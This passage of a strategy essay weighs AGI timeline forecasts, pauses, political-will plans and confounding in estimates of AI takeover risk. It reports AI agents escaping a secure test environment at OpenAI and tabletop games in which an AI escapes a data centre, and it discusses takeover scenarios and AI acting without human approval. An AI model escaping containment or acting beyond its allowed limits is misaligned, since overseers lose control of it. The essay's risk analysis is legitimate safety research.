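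Another argument for focusing on early dates is that they are more dangerous. In the three-period example, AGI arrives by 2035 in half of all futures, but those futures account for 15 of the 19 points of total risk. Delaney thinks this favours focusing on early dates for people who consider the overall risk fairly low, since the few catastrophes they expect would mostly follow an unusually early arrival. People who think catastrophe very likely may reach the opposite conclusion, because they expect humanity to survive mostly in futures where AGI arrives late, and those may be the only futures in which extra work can succeed.

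Both conclusions can follow from the same model. Suppose a project multiplies the odds of survival by 1.5 whenever AGI arrives. An optimist who puts the chance of survival at 70% with early AGI and 90% with late AGI would expect gains of 7.8 and 3.1 percentage points, which favours working on early AGI. A pessimist who puts those chances at 5% and 50% would expect gains of 2.3 and 10 points, which favours working on late AGI. The project helps most when the chance of survival is close to 50%, so a higher risk from early AGI favours working on it only up to a point.

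Early dates are also easier to plan for. If AGI arrives soon, its developers will probably be today's leading companies, using something like today's methods. If it follows a long slump in AI progress, it may depend on techniques that nobody has invented yet, and safety research on current systems may be irrelevant. But some useful work, such as training researchers and building up savings, doesn't require predicting how AGI will be built. Delaney also points out that the politics may improve with time if the Trump administration is unusually unlikely to regulate AI.

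Finally, someone who prepares for an early date can change plans if AGI hasn't arrived by then, but someone who prepares for a late date can't recover the lost years if it comes early. This is a good reason to postpone work that people can do just as well later, but not work that needs many steps in sequence. An international agreement may take years of negotiation, and a recruitment programme grows through the people it has already recruited. MacAskill and Taylor give the example of supporting candidates for junior political offices, who could hold more powerful offices by 2035 only if they start early enough.

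### Why a researcher and a funder may choose different dates

People who can start useful work at once have more reason to focus on early dates. Forethought thinks it plausible that researchers and policymakers who already know the field well can exceed the 29% or 54% threshold and should focus on the 2027 scenario. For example, an employee at a leading AI company may be able to change how the company tests its next model, but could lose that influence if another company or a government takes the lead.

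A large funder faces different limits. The supply of experienced people can't grow much in a year or two, and new organisations take time to set up, so it would be hard to spend tens of billions of dollars effectively before the end of 2027. By 2035 there would be more trained people to hire. A funder might also have a long period in which to pay for a great many AI systems that were as capable as human researchers and still under control. MacAskill and Taylor therefore think that funders should focus on scenarios closer to 2035.

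Suppose a researcher could cut takeover risk by twice as much in the 2027 scenario as in the 2035 one, while a funder could cut it by three times as much in 2035 as in 2027 (both ratios are invented). Multiplying these ratios by Taylor's values gives the researcher a leverage of 0.42 in 2027 and 0.27 in 2035, and the funder a leverage of 0.21 in 2027 and 0.81 in 2035. The researcher's units are not comparable with the funder's. If both think the two dates are equally likely, the researcher should prepare for 2027 and the funder for 2035. The researcher should switch to 2035 if it is more than about 1.6 times as likely as 2027, and the funder should switch to 2027 if it is more than about 3.9 times as likely as 2035.

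An observer might wrongly infer from their choices that the researcher expects AGI sooner. Delaney makes the same point about careers, saying that staff at frontier companies should focus more on very early dates and secondary school pupils on later ones, even if their forecasts are identical.

### Current forecasts

In November 2026, some prominent forecasts moved sharply towards earlier dates. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as the historical rate, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. From these figures, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive of the AI Futures Project's model forecasts had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November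 below 4%.

The project's forecast for 2027 is a "superhuman AI researcher", meaning AI able to replace the best human AI researchers. This milestone is close to Forethought's full automation of AI research. Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

Lifland and colleagues used several methods to forecast when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive. Simple extrapolations of recent trends gave dates between July 2027 and the middle of 2028. They also took their existing model and kept only the simulated histories in which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026, which gave a median of February 2027. Keeping only those histories is also conditioning, but on evidence about the present, which no policy can change.

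Each of these dates is the middle of a wide range. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) gives full distributions for an earlier milestone, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its AI coding tools.

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
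| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Three people who shared a model and most of their evidence agreed to within six months on the earliest plausible date but differed by four decades on the latest. A plan that covers Kokotajlo's range could miss half of Lifland's. The medians also move quickly. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for this milestone moved from late 2029 at the start of the year to mid-2028 by April. By August it was November 2027.

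Others read the November evidence differently. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, accepts that AI is speeding up AI research but denies that this shows superintelligence will soon follow. AI that is superhuman at AI research might still need data from other fields that takes a long time to collect, and METR did not study that step. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6–12 months and that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030.

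Recent AI progress gives some reason to take the forecasts of early AGI seriously. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Todd checked forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that nearly everyone had expected slower progress, with superforecasters making the largest errors. That casts doubt on the 40% chance of AGI by 2070 that superforecasters gave in the review of Carlsmith's report. But Todd's comparison covers existing capabilities over a short period, so it can't show whether Tadepalli's bottleneck is real.

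### New dates with the same leverage

A new forecast changes the probability of each arrival date, but it need not change the leverage a project would have if AGI arrived on that date. The table below lists three projects of the kinds Delaney discusses, with invented leverage figures in arbitrary units. The last two columns show each project's expected leverage, which is the sum of its leverage for each date multiplied by that date's probability. The first of these columns uses probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25% for the three dates, and the second uses 70%, 20% and 10%.

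| Project | Leverage in 2027 | Leverage in 2035 | Leverage in 2045 | Benefit at 40/35/25 | Benefit at 70/20/10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy work inside AI companies | 10 | 4 | 1 | 5.7 | 7.9 |
| US government policy | 7 | 7 | 5 | 6.5 | 6.8 |
| Recruiting students | 0 | 8 | 10 | 5.3 | 2.6 |

With the original forecast, government policy is the best of the three projects overall, but a planner who prepared for only one date would never choose it, because another project is better on each date. With the new forecast, policy work inside companies comes first and the expected benefit of recruiting students halves, even though neither project's effectiveness has changed on any of the three dates.

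The same evidence can justify changing one person's plans but not another's. Suppose the researcher and funder described above thought AGI was twice as likely to arrive in 2035 as in 2027, so both were preparing for 2035. If new evidence makes 2027 three times as likely as 2035, the researcher should switch to preparing for 2027. The funder should keep preparing for 2035, because switching would be justified only if 2027 were about 3.9 times as likely.

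Evidence that changes when we expect AGI sometimes also changes how much leverage we expect to have. The acceleration that made Lifland and colleagues expect an earlier arrival might also mean faster progress afterwards, which would leave less time to use early AI systems for safety work. Leverage also falls as a date approaches. When MacAskill and Taylor published their note in January 2026, the end of 2027 was almost two years away, but by December 2026 only about 13 months remained. An 18-month project started then would have no leverage if AGI arrived by the end of 2027, however likely that had become.

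An estimate of a project's leverage that assumes AGI arrives by a given date also can't include the benefit of changing that date. Lifland and colleagues responded to their own forecast by calling for an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement. Part of the purpose would be to stop a superhuman AI researcher from arriving in 2027. A planner who compared projects on the assumption that the forecast would come true would give the proposal no credit for preventing that arrival.

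## Conditioning on there being no pause

Lifland and colleagues forecast a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They also want such a slowdown, which doesn't contradict the forecast, because the forecast covers only futures without one.

The overall chance of such AI arriving also depends on how likely a slowdown is. Suppose a forecaster thinks it has a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 if nobody slows development, and that there is a 15% chance of a slowdown long enough to prevent this. The overall chance is then 0.85 × 0.6, or 51%. A business planning for 2028 needs the 51%, but a government deciding whether to impose the slowdown needs the 60%, because that is the chance the slowdown would eliminate.

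### How a default becomes a prediction

The AI Futures Project's scenario AI 2027, published in 2025, ended in human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. Semafor later described it as a "gloomy prediction of what will happen if AI progress continues unchecked". The host of 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a July 2026 interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, left out that condition, introducing AI 2027 as having predicted that AI will eventually cause one of those two outcomes. Omitting the condition changes the forecast little for Kokotajlo, who thinks a slowdown is unlikely, but it would change the forecast a lot for an author who gave a slowdown even odds.

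*AI 2040*, the next scenario from Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, is instead conditioned on the American and Chinese governments agreeing to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls the scenario "a recommendation, not a prediction", but Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that this applies only to its main proposals. The rest is what the group thinks would happen if governments adopted them. For example, Americans receive a larger AI dividend than foreigners because the group expects politicians to choose that, although it would prefer that foreigners received more. *AI 2027* and *AI 2040* are therefore both conditional forecasts, and someone who reads them as a pessimistic and an optimistic prediction will think the group changed its mind.

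"Default" is also an imprecise name for the condition. AI 2040 includes a Plan D, for "do nothing" or "default", in which companies race to automate AI research and governments put AI systems in charge of military work. People would have to choose each of these steps, and they could still change course later. The AI Futures Project has run about 100 tabletop exercises, most of them starting a few months before the automation of AI research, in which players do what they think their company or government would realistically do. Kokotajlo says that leaders in these exercises often reverse course after an incident such as an AI escaping from a data centre, and agree to shut everything down, usually too late. A forecast of the default may therefore include some late pauses that a forecast conditioned on no pause would exclude.

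### Greenblatt's five levels of political will

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt sorts futures by how hard people try to prevent a takeover. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, describes a plan for each level of political will, plus a Plan E for futures with almost none. (Greenblatt's letters do not match those in AI 2040, where Plan B includes sabotaging Chinese AI projects.)

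| Plan | Who makes the effort | Time or resources for safety |
|---|---|---|
| A | Many countries, cooperating closely | About 10 years |
| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years |
| C | The leading AI company | Its lead over rivals, 2 to 9 months |
| D | A small team inside a company that gives it little support | A limited share of the company's computing power |
| E | Almost nobody | Almost none |

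Under Plan A, the extra years allow heavy investment in safety and a slow, controlled increase in AI capabilities. Under Plan C, the company has only months, so it aims to hand safety research over to AI systems quickly, even if the handover is makeshift. Under Plan D, the team tries to get useful research from its existing AI systems and to prepare for a handover that might be safe.

Greenblatt puts the risk of AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. These figures allow a rough estimate of how much increasing political will would reduce risk. Moving ten percentage points of probability from E to A would cut total risk by 0.1 × 68, or 6.8 points, if the futures that moved took on Plan A's risk. Going from indifference to a treaty in one step is unlikely, but the move can be split into four: E to D, D to C, C to B and B to A. Moving ten points through all four steps would cut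 risk by the same 6.8 points, an average of 1.7 points per step, whatever the risks under the middle plans.

Making a plan safer lowers overall risk by the reduction in that plan's risk times the chance that people follow it. If Plan D has a 40% chance, research would have to lower the risk under D by 4.25 points to match the 1.7-point reduction from an average ten-point move of probability between plans. If Plan A has a 10% chance, research that helps only under Plan A could lower overall risk by at most 0.7 points, even if it removed the plan's entire 7% risk. Moving probability to Plan A is valuable, but reducing the risk under it further would help little.

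Comparing particular moves requires a probability for every plan and a risk for each of the middle three. The table takes 7% and 75% from Greenblatt, and all its other inputs are illustrative.

| Plan | Probability | Takeover risk | Contribution to total risk | Saved by moving ten points of probability one plan up | Saved by cutting the plan's risk by a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 7% | 0.4 | – | 0.04 |
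| B | 15% | 20% | 3.0 | 1.3 | 0.3 |
| C | 30% | 35% | 10.5 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| D | 30% | 55% | 16.5 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| E | 20% | 75% | 15.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 |

Total risk is about 45%. Someone who assumes that no government slows AI development considers only plans C, D and E, which gives a risk of 52.5% (42 points out of 80). Moving ten points of probability from C to B would lower total risk by 1.5 points, but it would *raise* the risk given no government slowdown to 55%. This rise is another composition effect, because C is the safest of the three plans that remain.

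### Why concentrate on plans C and D?

Greenblatt concludes from the probabilities and the risks that people should work mainly on plans C and D, and stresses the role of AI companies' staff and leaders. The arithmetic supports this conclusion better for some kinds of work than for others.

Greenblatt's argument holds up well for work that makes a plan safer, since such work matters most under plans that are both likely and dangerous. Plans C and D contribute 27 of the 45 points in the illustrative table. Plan E contributes another 15, but a safety technique does little good in a company where nobody will use it, and Greenblatt recommends building political will for that plan instead.

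The value of work that moves probability between plans depends on the difference in risk between neighbouring plans and how much probability the work can move, not on each plan's contribution to total risk. In the table, moving from E to D or from D to C lowers risk by 2 points, and moving from C to B lowers it by 1.5. An effort that could move ten points of probability from D to C would therefore reduce risk about as much as one that could move 13.3 points from C to B.

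Greenblatt's emphasis on company staff could still be right for both kinds of work. Moving from Plan D to Plan C takes a decision by the leaders of one company, whose employees can argue with them directly. Moving from Plan C to Plan B takes a decision by the US government. But this argument is about who can be persuaded, which the risk figures don't measure, so an official in Washington could accept every number in the table and reasonably concentrate on Plan B.

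The probabilities may also have changed since October 2025. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours in July 2026 that governance was going better than he had expected a year or two earlier, and alignment somewhat worse. If he is right, plans that need stronger political support are now more likely, but the risk under each plan may have risen. An analysis that assumes no pause would include any increase in risk but omit the improved odds of those plans.

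### A plan with a 5–20% chance

AI 2040's own Plan A is a verified agreement between the United States and China, later joined by other countries with large AI programmes or parts of the chip supply chain. It would ban the rapid "intelligence explosions" that could follow if AI systems took over AI research. Developers would publish how they train their models, and other companies and countries would catch up. Because computing power would keep growing during the slowdown, each side would be able to destroy the other's new data centres if the deal collapsed. Each country would regulate its own companies. AI development would pause at roughly the level of top human experts, and the pause could continue indefinitely if alignment remained unsolved.

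The scenario puts the chance of this plan, or something like it, at 5–20%. Even if it happens, Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at roughly 15%. He worries most that regulators will mistakenly approve a dangerous system, most likely in the early years while they are inexperienced. His second worry is that the deal will break down, perhaps because of a war over Taiwan unrelated to AI. Under current conditions, he thinks AI systems would "more likely than not" turn on people.

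Suppose "more likely than not" means 60% (he gave no number) and, as a simplification, that outcome and total catastrophe are equally bad. If the plan has a 5% chance, total risk is 0.05 × 15% + 0.95 × 60%, or about 58%. If it has a 20% chance, total risk is 51%. In the 5% case, assuming no pause raises the estimate only from 58% to 60%, so a reader who only wants to know how worried to be can ignore the plan.

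If the plan causes the whole 45-point difference in risk, every percentage point added to its chance cuts total risk by 0.45 points, whatever the starting chance. A funder's campaign that raised the chance from 5% to 7% would cut total risk by 0.9 points, as would one that raised it from 20% to 22%. If the starting chance were 10%, raising it by two points would reduce total risk as much as research that lowered the risk without the plan from 60% to 59%.

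Advocates sometimes take this too far. A low starting probability can be evidence that the chance is hard to change. Suppose a campaign raises the odds of an agreement by a tenth. If the chance starts at 20%, it rises to about 21.6%, and the campaign lowers the risk by 0.7 percentage points. If the chance starts at 5%, it rises to about 5.5%, and the campaign lowers the risk by 0.2 points. Advocacy is less than a third as valuable when the plan is unlikely, though it might still be good value if it is cheap or if few people are doing it. To show that it is poor value, a critic must estimate how much the campaign would change the odds and what else the money could buy.

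Kokotajlo's group has also run about ten tabletop exercises that begin with the United States and China already interested in such a deal. He reports much better results on average than in the standard games, but some still ended badly. In roughly two games, the players only restricted computing power and made little progress on alignment for several years, and then a new administration raced ahead to a misaligned superintelligence. In another, alignment succeeded but the American president became a dictator. Ten games among invited players are weak evidence about the 15%. They provide no evidence about the 5–20%, because they assume from the start that both countries are interested in a deal.

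### The objection that rival states won't agree

The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) raises the common objection that the hard part is getting rival states to commit to a new institution, which they probably won't do if it makes them share data and risk losing a competitive advantage. AI 2040's plan includes that kind of sharing. A reader of the launch post objected that the scenario assumes politicians will have adopted the AI safety community's way of thinking by 2028, including the idea that AI policy is inseparable from competition with China. The same reader thought the US government was more likely to take over the AI companies.

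Kokotajlo accepts much of this. He thinks a major deal with China and making companies go much slower are both unlikely, and that full transparency about research is probably the least likely. But he argues that people in Washington, who know what is politically possible now, are bad at predicting what will be possible after a few more years of AI progress. He points to political reversals within two years, and to the United States and the Soviet Union, which became close wartime allies despite deep hostility. These examples are reasons not to put the chance near zero, but they don't show that it is high, and the 5–20% range already reflects that.

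Feasibility also affects which kind of pause he recommends. If he were convinced that agreements could hold for decades, he might prefer AI 2040's Plan S, which shuts down frontier AI. If a ten-year slowdown required simply trusting the Chinese government, he would want something faster.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) reached a more restrictive recommendation by comparing whole futures. *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* singles out a report that Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher wrote for MIRI in May 2025 as the broadest published plan. Barnett and Scher consider four courses that events might take:

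- Off Switch and Halt: countries build the legal and technical means to stop dangerous AI development, and then stop it.
- US National Project: the US government races to build superintelligence before its rivals do.
- Light-Touch: companies carry on with little government intervention.
- Threat of Sabotage: states slow one another down by threatening to attack AI projects that get too far ahead.

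According to *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans*, Barnett and Scher think Off Switch and Halt is the best strategy because it depends on the fewest conditions and has several ways of succeeding. But a plan with fewer conditions isn't always more likely to work. A plan that needs one thing with a 10% chance is less likely to work than a plan that needs three independent things with a 60% chance each, which have a 22% chance of all happening. The better reason to lay out four futures is to show what each one assumes. Assuming no pause rules out Off Switch and Halt entirely, and perhaps part of Threat of Sabotage, since fear of attack could slow development without any agreement.

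An off switch is also valuable before anyone decides to use it. Suppose there is a 20% chance that governments will want a long slowdown, and a 50% chance that they could then carry one out, for a 10% chance overall. Preparations that raised the chance of carrying it out to 75% would raise the overall chance to 15%, even if governments were no more likely to want a slowdown. If each additional percentage point reduces risk by 0.45 points, those preparations would reduce risk by about 2.3 points.

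There is some disagreement about how much preparation governments need to slow AI development. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says the world currently lacks tools for controlling the speed of automated AI development and asks the US government to back international work on them. But the AI Futures Project thinks the US government could already require American companies to slow down, with little setup time, and Kokotajlo notes that inspectors could visit data centres tomorrow and check that the chips are cold.

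Both can be right. Switching off the chips is possible now but would also stop them serving customers, at enormous cost. The missing tools would prevent large training runs while letting data centres keep serving customers. Kokotajlo estimates that developing and making the first such hardware would cost less than $10 billion. By making a pause cheaper, the tools could also make governments more willing to try one.

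### The pauses of 2026

Forecasts that assume nobody will pause became harder to interpret in 2026, because companies did pause. In September, OpenAI halted training for the second time after its AI agents again escaped from a secure test environment, according to Kahn (2026), *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*. The company has since stopped giving frontier models internet access during training, according to Campbell (2026), *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*.

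Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had by then called for the industry to go slower, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that work on preventing risks needed time to keep up with AI's capabilities. At the end of November he announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. In a passage that StanislavKrym (2026) quotes in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei gives the reason as a higher standard of alignment and of security for the model's weights. Anthropic's delay was a precaution that no incident had prompted, whereas OpenAI had halted in response to a failure, so even two pauses in the same autumn are different evidence about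 how dangerous AI looked at the time.

None of this makes Lifland and colleagues' forecast obsolete, since they excluded only a *substantial* slowdown. But "pause" can now mean anything from one company delaying a training run by six weeks to a ban lasting decades. AI 2040's Plan A is hard to classify. It includes a complete halt of about six months in 2029 and another in the late 2030s, but between them AI transforms the economy, which at times doubles in size every year. An estimate "given no pause" is of little use unless its author says who would have to pause, and for how long, to violate the condition.

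In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) criticises people who picture building AI as rolling dice with a set probability of disaster, and argues that the size of the risk depends on how developers and societies act. Yet the same essay calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", on the grounds that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that developers can build it safely. Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

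So Amodei considers stopping possible for Anthropic, and must mean that a pause is infeasible for the industry or the world as a whole. One company may be able to assume that fairly, but the assumption doesn't suit laws or talks with China, which are meant to change what everyone does. "Undesirable" is a different objection, and a stronger one in this context. Someone could estimate risk over all futures, count all the risk a pause would remove, and still reject it because it would delay benefits or risk letting a rival get ahead.

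*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reverses the order of the options. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume development only if that fails and China seems determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead over China allows, whereas Amodei appears to think slowing down at home could be enough. If Lifland is right about the time needed, an analysis that assumes no international pause leaves out most of the achievable reduction in risk.

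### How little a short pause changes

Lifland also reports an estimate, from the AI Futures Project's model, of how much time Anthropic's measures would gain. Besides the delay, Anthropic will experiment with waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making future models more capable. Amodei has proposed that the law require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days.

| Measure | Median delay in the model |
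|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait, kept up while AI research is being automated | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research, 4 weeks to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| 60–90-day wait from January 2027, applied to every model improvement | About 2 months to full automation of AI research, 3.5–5 months to automation of nearly all white-collar work |

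A six-week delay to pretraining sets progress back by two or three days because Anthropic's other research continues. A waiting period has a larger effect because it applies to every new model, so each one is later to help build the next. Lifland thinks the forecasting model somewhat underestimates the effect of the pretraining delay. The figures for the longer wait are medians of wide distributions.

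McAleese guesses that each year of delay removes about one percentage point of AI risk. At that rate, two and a half days remove about 0.007 points, and the two months from a 60–90-day wait remove about 0.17. The guess is very rough, and a day may be worth more when capable AI systems can help with safety research. Still, the direct benefit of a few days is tiny compared with the 6.8 points from Greenblatt's ten-point move from Plan E to Plan A.

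Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This is compatible with Lifland's estimate, because a delay can set the company back substantially and still give the world very little extra time. Critics focused on how little time the world would gain. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, had earlier compared Amodei's approach to slowing a car from 90 to 50 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After reading about the 14-day wait, Häggström thought 85 km/h would have been more accurate than 50. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agreed with several of the proposed laws but considered even the standard that Anthropic sets for the industry badly inadequate.

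The delay could matter more through its effect on other companies and governments than through the days gained. At the earlier figure of 0.45 points of risk for each point of probability, the delay's direct saving of 0.007 points is what we would get from raising the chance of an agreement like AI 2040's by less than 0.02 percentage points. Amodei hopes that other companies will copy responsible practices, and Kokotajlo thinks China would take the United States more seriously in negotiations if it had already accepted costly limits at home. If Anthropic's example helps even slightly in either way, that would outweigh the direct saving. The example could also make an agreement less likely, if governments conclude that companies are slowing down well enough by themselves.

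## Why risk given a pause is not the effect of a pause

OpenAI halted training in September 2026 because its agents had escaped from a test environment. Someone who knew only that the company had paused could reasonably have guessed that its systems were more dangerous than they had seemed. But the danger led to the pause, and the pause may still have reduced that danger. If most pauses come about this way, worlds with a pause could be riskier on average than worlds without one, even if every pause reduces risk.

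Pearl's "do" notation distinguishes two quantities. P(D|pause) is the risk in the worlds where a pause happens. P(D|do(pause)) is the risk if somebody made the world pause, whatever it would have done otherwise. A government deciding whether to pause needs P(D|do(pause)), but an estimate of risk "given a pause" may well be P(D|pause).

### A helpful pause that looks harmful

Suppose that alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy, and that governments are more likely to pause when it is hard because they see more alarming failures (the figures are invented).

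| | Alignment is hard | Alignment is easy |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of a pause | 40% | 10% |
| Risk with a pause | 50% | 5% |
| Risk without a pause | 80% | 10% |

A pause lowers the risk in both columns. Suppose there are 200 equally likely futures, 100 hard and 100 easy. A pause occurs in 50 of them, 40 hard and 10 easy, and 20.5 of those 50 end in catastrophe (41%). Of the 150 futures without a pause, 60 hard and 90 easy, 57 end in catastrophe (38%). An observer comparing these rates would conclude that pausing is slightly dangerous.

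If governments paused in all 200 futures, 55 would end in catastrophe, or 27.5%. If they paused in none, 90 would, or 45%. Pausing for certain therefore cuts risk by 17.5 percentage points compared with never pausing, and by 11.25 points compared with the total risk of 38.75% when governments behave as they do in the table.

The two calculations use the same risks and differ only in how they weight hard and easy futures:

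P(D|pause) = P(hard|pause) × 50% + P(easy|pause) × 5% = 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 5% = 41%

P(D|do(pause)) = P(hard) × 50% + P(easy) × 5% = 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 5% = 27.5%

Learning that a pause happened raises the probability that alignment is hard from 50% to 80%, but if a government causes a pause, the probability stays at 50%, because halting a training run can't make alignment harder.

Statisticians call this confounding. A third factor, here the difficulty of alignment, affects both the action and the outcome, so the two are correlated for reasons other than the action's effect. Unlike the variables behind post-treatment bias, a confounder exists before the actor decides.

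Without a pause, the fifty futures that paused would have had a risk of 66%, since four fifths of them are hard. The pause therefore lowered their risk by 25 points. But they started out 28 points riskier than the other futures, which had a risk of 38%, so even after the pause their risk was 3 points higher.

Confounding can also make a pause look more effective than it is. Suppose competent and incompetent governments are equally common, and competent ones pause in 40% of futures while incompetent ones pause in 10%. Competent governments also handle everything else better, so risk under them is 30% without a pause and 20% with one, compared with 70% and 60% under incompetent governments. Overall, risk is then 28% in futures with a pause and 54% in futures without one. That gap is 26 points, but a pause lowers risk by only 10 points under either kind of government.

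Both distortions could affect the published figures for pauses. The earlier calculations treated the whole 45-point difference between Kokotajlo's 15% risk under AI 2040's Plan A and an assumed 60% without it as the effect of the plan. But a world in which the United States and China reach such a deal probably has calmer relations and more capable regulators than the average world. If these advantages explain a third of the difference, each percentage point added to the plan's chance of adoption reduces risk by 0.3 points instead of 0.45. If the two countries agree mainly because AI has frightened them, the plan may reduce risk by more than 45 points in the worlds that adopt it.

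### Two reasons for a late arrival

Estimates of risk by arrival date have the same problem. AGI might arrive in 2045 because it was hard to build or because a treaty held it back. If every step up to AGI took years longer than expected, the steps after it will probably be slow too, which gives people time to notice and correct mistakes. A delay caused by a treaty is not evidence that later steps will be slow. They may still be easy, with developers waiting for permission to take them.

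MacAskill and Taylor think takeover is less likely if advanced AI arrives later, partly because they expect progress to be slower in that case. This inference is reasonable if technical difficulty causes the delay, but less reasonable if a treaty does.

For example, suppose that AGI arrives after 2040 because of technical difficulty in 80% of the futures where it arrives that late, with a risk of 12%, and because of a treaty in the other 20%, with a risk of 30%. A forecaster asked for the risk given AGI after 2040 should answer 15.6%. A diplomat who took that as the risk after a successful treaty would be out by a factor of nearly two. (The treaty's risk could also be the lower of the two, if the years of delay went into safety research.)

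### Dry tinder

A treaty can also change the world in ways that a natural delay would not. Tom Davidson's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, published by Forethought, raises this objection to the AI 2040 plan, which holds back progress in AI software from about 2030 while the stock of computer chips keeps growing. Davidson compares the chips to dry tinder that people pile up inside a city after stopping a fire at the gates.

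Davidson reads the plan's figures as implying that total computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. The explosion would therefore run 25 times as fast as it would have without the deal if the deal broke down in 2033, and about 600 times as fast if it broke down in 2040. An explosion that would have taken a year would take two weeks after a breakdown in 2033 and less than a day after one in 2040.

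Unused algorithms would also accumulate during a pause, because companies would publish new ones and the treaty countries would ban those they judged too dangerous. A country that broke the treaty could then start using all the banned algorithms at once. More countries and companies would have enough chips to try this, and the worry that another might secretly succeed first would give each a reason to cheat.

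The objection's force depends on how dangerous the world would be without the deal. Let q be the chance that the deal breaks down. The risk after signing is then

q × (risk after a breakdown) + (1 − q) × (risk if the deal holds).

*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* cites an estimate by one of the plan's co-authors that an international slowdown has about a 50% chance of breaking down or degrading significantly within ten years. Suppose q is 50% and the risk is 5% if the deal holds. If the risk without a deal were 99%, signing would lower it to 52.5% even if every breakdown ended in catastrophe. If the risk without a deal were 10%, signing would raise it if the risk after a breakdown exceeded 15%. Davidson makes the same contrast and adds that if a chip shortage would have prevented any fast explosion, the stockpile could create one.

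A forecast that assumes the pause holds leaves out the chance that it fails. One Plan A author puts the chance of a great future at 95% if governments execute the plan well for ten years, 50% under a crude slowdown enforced only by limits on computing power, and 20% with no slowdown. The 75-point gap between the first and last figures overstates the effect of signing a deal, because signing doesn't guarantee ten years of good execution. If half of signed deals were executed well and the other half left the world no better off than no slowdown, signing would give a 57.5% chance of a great future, a gain of 37.5 points instead of 75.

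### Making the build-up reversible

Plan A accepts that a breakdown of the deal could easily leave more risk than if there had been no slowdown, and ranks breakdown as a bigger danger than secret projects. It proposes making the build-up reversible. According to 80,000 Hours, each country would hold kill switches for the computing power that its rival adds after the deal.

The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, where it could not defend them against China, and China would build its own in Canada. If the deal failed, each side would destroy its own machines as it left, and the other could attack any that remained. Sites further from the rival would raise the chance that the two countries fight over the data centres, that one seizes and keeps them, or that neither bothers to destroy them. Both countries would keep a smaller reserve of chips, in roughly the proportions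 they held before the deal.

Davidson doubts that this would work, for three reasons:

- Inspectors might take days to detect cheating. By then the explosion could be over, or the cheat could have copied its AI systems elsewhere.
- Destroying the data centres might also take days, if the cheat had disabled the shutdown devices or flown in troops to defend the sites. With a third power such as Europe involved, each country would have to trust one rival to destroy another's machines.
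- The country that had kept to the deal might decide not to act.

The last worries Davidson most. Nuclear deterrence works because each side holds back for fear of retaliation, but this plan depends on the injured side attacking even though it knows it will lose its own data centres too. It would also have to destroy chip factories and the robots that could rebuild them, which by then could be most of the physical economy. China would have a further reason to hesitate, because in 2040 it would have more than half as much computing power as the United States under the plan, but only a tenth as much once both were down to their reserves.

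As the stockpile grows, Davidson suggests, the countries could leave the decision to bomb data centres to highly reliable AI systems, which would act without human approval. Davidson's main alternative is to start the other way round, by banning new chips and letting software improve slowly. This builds up less potential for sudden progress, and the world could add chips later if software proved too hard to control, whereas few governments would agree to scrap chips they already had. The drawback is that better software may produce smaller models that reason in ways people can't read, while more computing power allows large models that reason in plain language. Software also leaks to secret projects more easily than chips do, and a reader of the Forethought post replied that software is less predictable and harder to govern.

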